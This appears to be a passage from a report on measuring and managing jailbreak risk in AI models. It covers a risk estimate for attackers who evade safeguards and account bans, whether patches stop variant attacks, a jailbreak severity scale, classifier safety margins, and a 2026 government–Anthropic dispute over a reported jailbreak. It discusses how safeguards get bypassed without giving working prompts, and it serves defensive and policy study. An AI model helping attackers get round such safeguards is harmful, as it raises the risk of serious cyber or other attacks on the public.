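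Clymer and colleagues combine these measures in a single estimate of risk. Experts first write a set of requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time. The result is *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

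The developer then estimates the extra harm that the assistant causes in a year:

*aD* ∫ [*p*<sub>safe</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers spend time *t*. The two *p* terms are the chances of success after time *t* with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant. (The paper prints a different curve in place of *p*<sub>none</sub>, apparently by mistake.) Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down. If someone can usefully make *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded assistant and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with a safeguarded one.

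Suppose 100 people a year each spend 30 days on an attempt and can use two answers a day. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, they each get 30 answers instead of 60, so they make as much progress as they would in 15 days without safeguards. Suppose also that the chance of success is 1% with no assistant and 2% after 15 days of help without safeguards, and that each further day of such help adds 0.2 percentage points.

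| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 4 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 1 |
| With safeguards, but twice as many attempts | 2% | 2 |
| With safeguards, but a universal jailbreak works for one day of each attempt | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| With safeguards, but a universal jailbreak works for six days of each attempt | 2.6% | 1.6 |

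These numbers are invented to illustrate how the parts interact. Fast patching limits the harm from a jailbreak that testers missed, while more attackers increase the harm even if the safeguards stay equally strong. More users also make it more likely that somebody will find and share a universal jailbreak, so others wouldn't have to work out how to evade the safeguards themselves.

Clymer and colleagues used their own example figures to simulate what happens after a universal jailbreak appears. Risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a promise to respond within one month was fast enough. It took that long because the attackers in their model need weeks or months to do serious harm. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't yet work for harms that take only a few days, and they call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

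The estimate also depends on who does the testing. If attackers are better than the testers, *E*(*r*) will be too high and the risk will look too low. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more skilled on average than the amateurs they represent, earn large bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. Two other assumptions seem more doubtful. One is that a public jailbreak would not increase the number of attempts, although an easy method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The other is that experts have identified the only way the assistant could raise risk above the limit. The sceptics' objection to red-teaming applies here, because the calculation leaves out any route that nobody thought of.

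### Do patches stop more than the original attack?

Rapid patching is much more valuable if a fix also stops attacks that nobody has reported yet. The evidence that fixes do this is strongest for attacks similar to the reported one. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its July classifier covers only the Amazon researchers' method. The company's 2025 retraining experiment is better evidence that fixes generalise, although the earlier and later attacks came from the same bounty.

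OpenAI's training against GPT-Red improved resistance even to whole classes of attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, but many attacks in those classes may still have worked. A developer should therefore expect a patch to stop most close variants and some less similar attacks, but should not assume that it stops every attack in the class.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure this. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several versions and gives each to a different tester. The developer can then measure how quickly patching stops people who start from slightly different attacks. A team could add a few attacks that break the same assumption with different wording. It could also count false alarms after each patch, because a classifier that blocked every request to repair code would stop the Amazon method too.

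### How severe is a jailbreak?

A developer also has to decide which findings justify an urgent response. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
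- Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets for which it works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a harmless example of a database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

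If a jailbreak gives no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. The same output is no use to an attacker today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

By this rule, the Amazon finding would probably score CJS-0, since weaker models found the same flaws. But a fair score would require testing the method on tasks that only the stronger model can do.

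Adding the scores can also hide a serious problem. A jailbreak that produces one devastating attack may score low on breadth, and it scores zero on discoverability if only a trusted researcher knows it, though that may change if the method leaks. Anthropic therefore treats the total as a minimum and lets staff raise the level if the output is dangerous enough by itself, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other open findings. The last reason covers some compositional risk, but only when at least one of the parts is already a known jailbreak, so a chain of harmless requests would not appear on the scale.

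#### Why some bypasses are nearly harmless

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra zone the safety margin. If a classifier blocks only clearly dangerous requests, any bypass is a serious failure. If it also blocks much safer requests, a small bypass may reach only routine work, such as looking for simple flaws in one's own code.

Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it stays within this zone, and at the end of June it considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor.

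This is a sensible way to interpret a bypass, but a minor one still deserves investigation because the same trick might work on a more dangerous request, and testers should try it on one. The margin can also change, as it did in August when Anthropic allowed more biology questions. That narrowed the zone in which a bypass would have been harmless, so older biology findings would need another look.

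### Must a developer show that nobody can bypass its safeguards?

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how to respond to a single jailbreak of a model already in use. The day after the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, White House technology adviser David Sacks said that officials had told Anthropic about a jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, Tom's Hardware reports. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He also accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

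Some officials also objected that Anthropic launched Fable 5 before a planned clearinghouse existed. The clearinghouse, part of a recent executive order, could have reviewed the release. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* notes that this oversight was supposed to be voluntary. It also suggests that officials may have wanted "unhackable" models, but this is the outlet's interpretation. Sacks publicly asked for a fix to one known jailbreak, which is a much smaller demand than proof that no others exist.

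Anthropic replied that if one narrow jailbreak could force a recall, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. A government that required withdrawal after each narrow jailbreak may differ little in practice from one that required perfect safeguards, because people will keep finding such jailbreaks. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports Anthropic's position that no developer can currently provide perfect safeguards.

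Security experts objected to the controls. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* argues that language models are inherently vulnerable to jailbreaks, so no government could consistently enforce a standard of perfect resistance. In the open letter, security professionals argued that this bypass gave attackers little, because other American and Chinese models could do the same work. One signatory, Alex Stamos, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that shutting down the best American models was dangerous while defenders were rushing to fix flaws.

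The argument about this bypass is a stronger reason to lift the controls than the fact that no model resists every jailbreak. That fact does not show that any particular model is safe to release, and it would be a reason to keep a sufficiently dangerous model from the public. Anthropic itself had treated the abilities of Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so officials had good reason to take a reported failure seriously, but less reason to treat all failures alike.

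In June, independent testers could have measured how much the bypass added to what people could already do with other models, whether it worked on harder targets, and how much skill it required. They could then have tested the patch against variations of the bypass. This would have been more useful than trying to prove that the safeguards would never fail, which testing can't do. The government and the company could have compared the results with a limit they had agreed on before release. Senator Mark Warner asked for something similar when he told CyberScoop that such restrictions need a transparent, risk-based process with clear rules.

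The two sides later moved in that direction. According to the Miami Herald, they reportedly began work on a joint framework for assessing risk on 18 June. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.

### What the rules require

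The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The requirement took effect in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, also calls for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. This goes beyond what most companies had promised in the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

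In the United States, the main commitments of autumn 2026 are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The value of these audits for red-teaming will depend on what the standards require, because an auditor might check only whether a company followed its own procedures, without attacking the model.

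The AI Act does not set a minimum number of testing hours or a maximum attack success rate. A developer could test extensively, document the work and still leave regulators unable to tell how often its testers find a weakness known to be there. Regulators and auditors can ask for that detection rate, along with the list of known attacks and the combinations testers tried.
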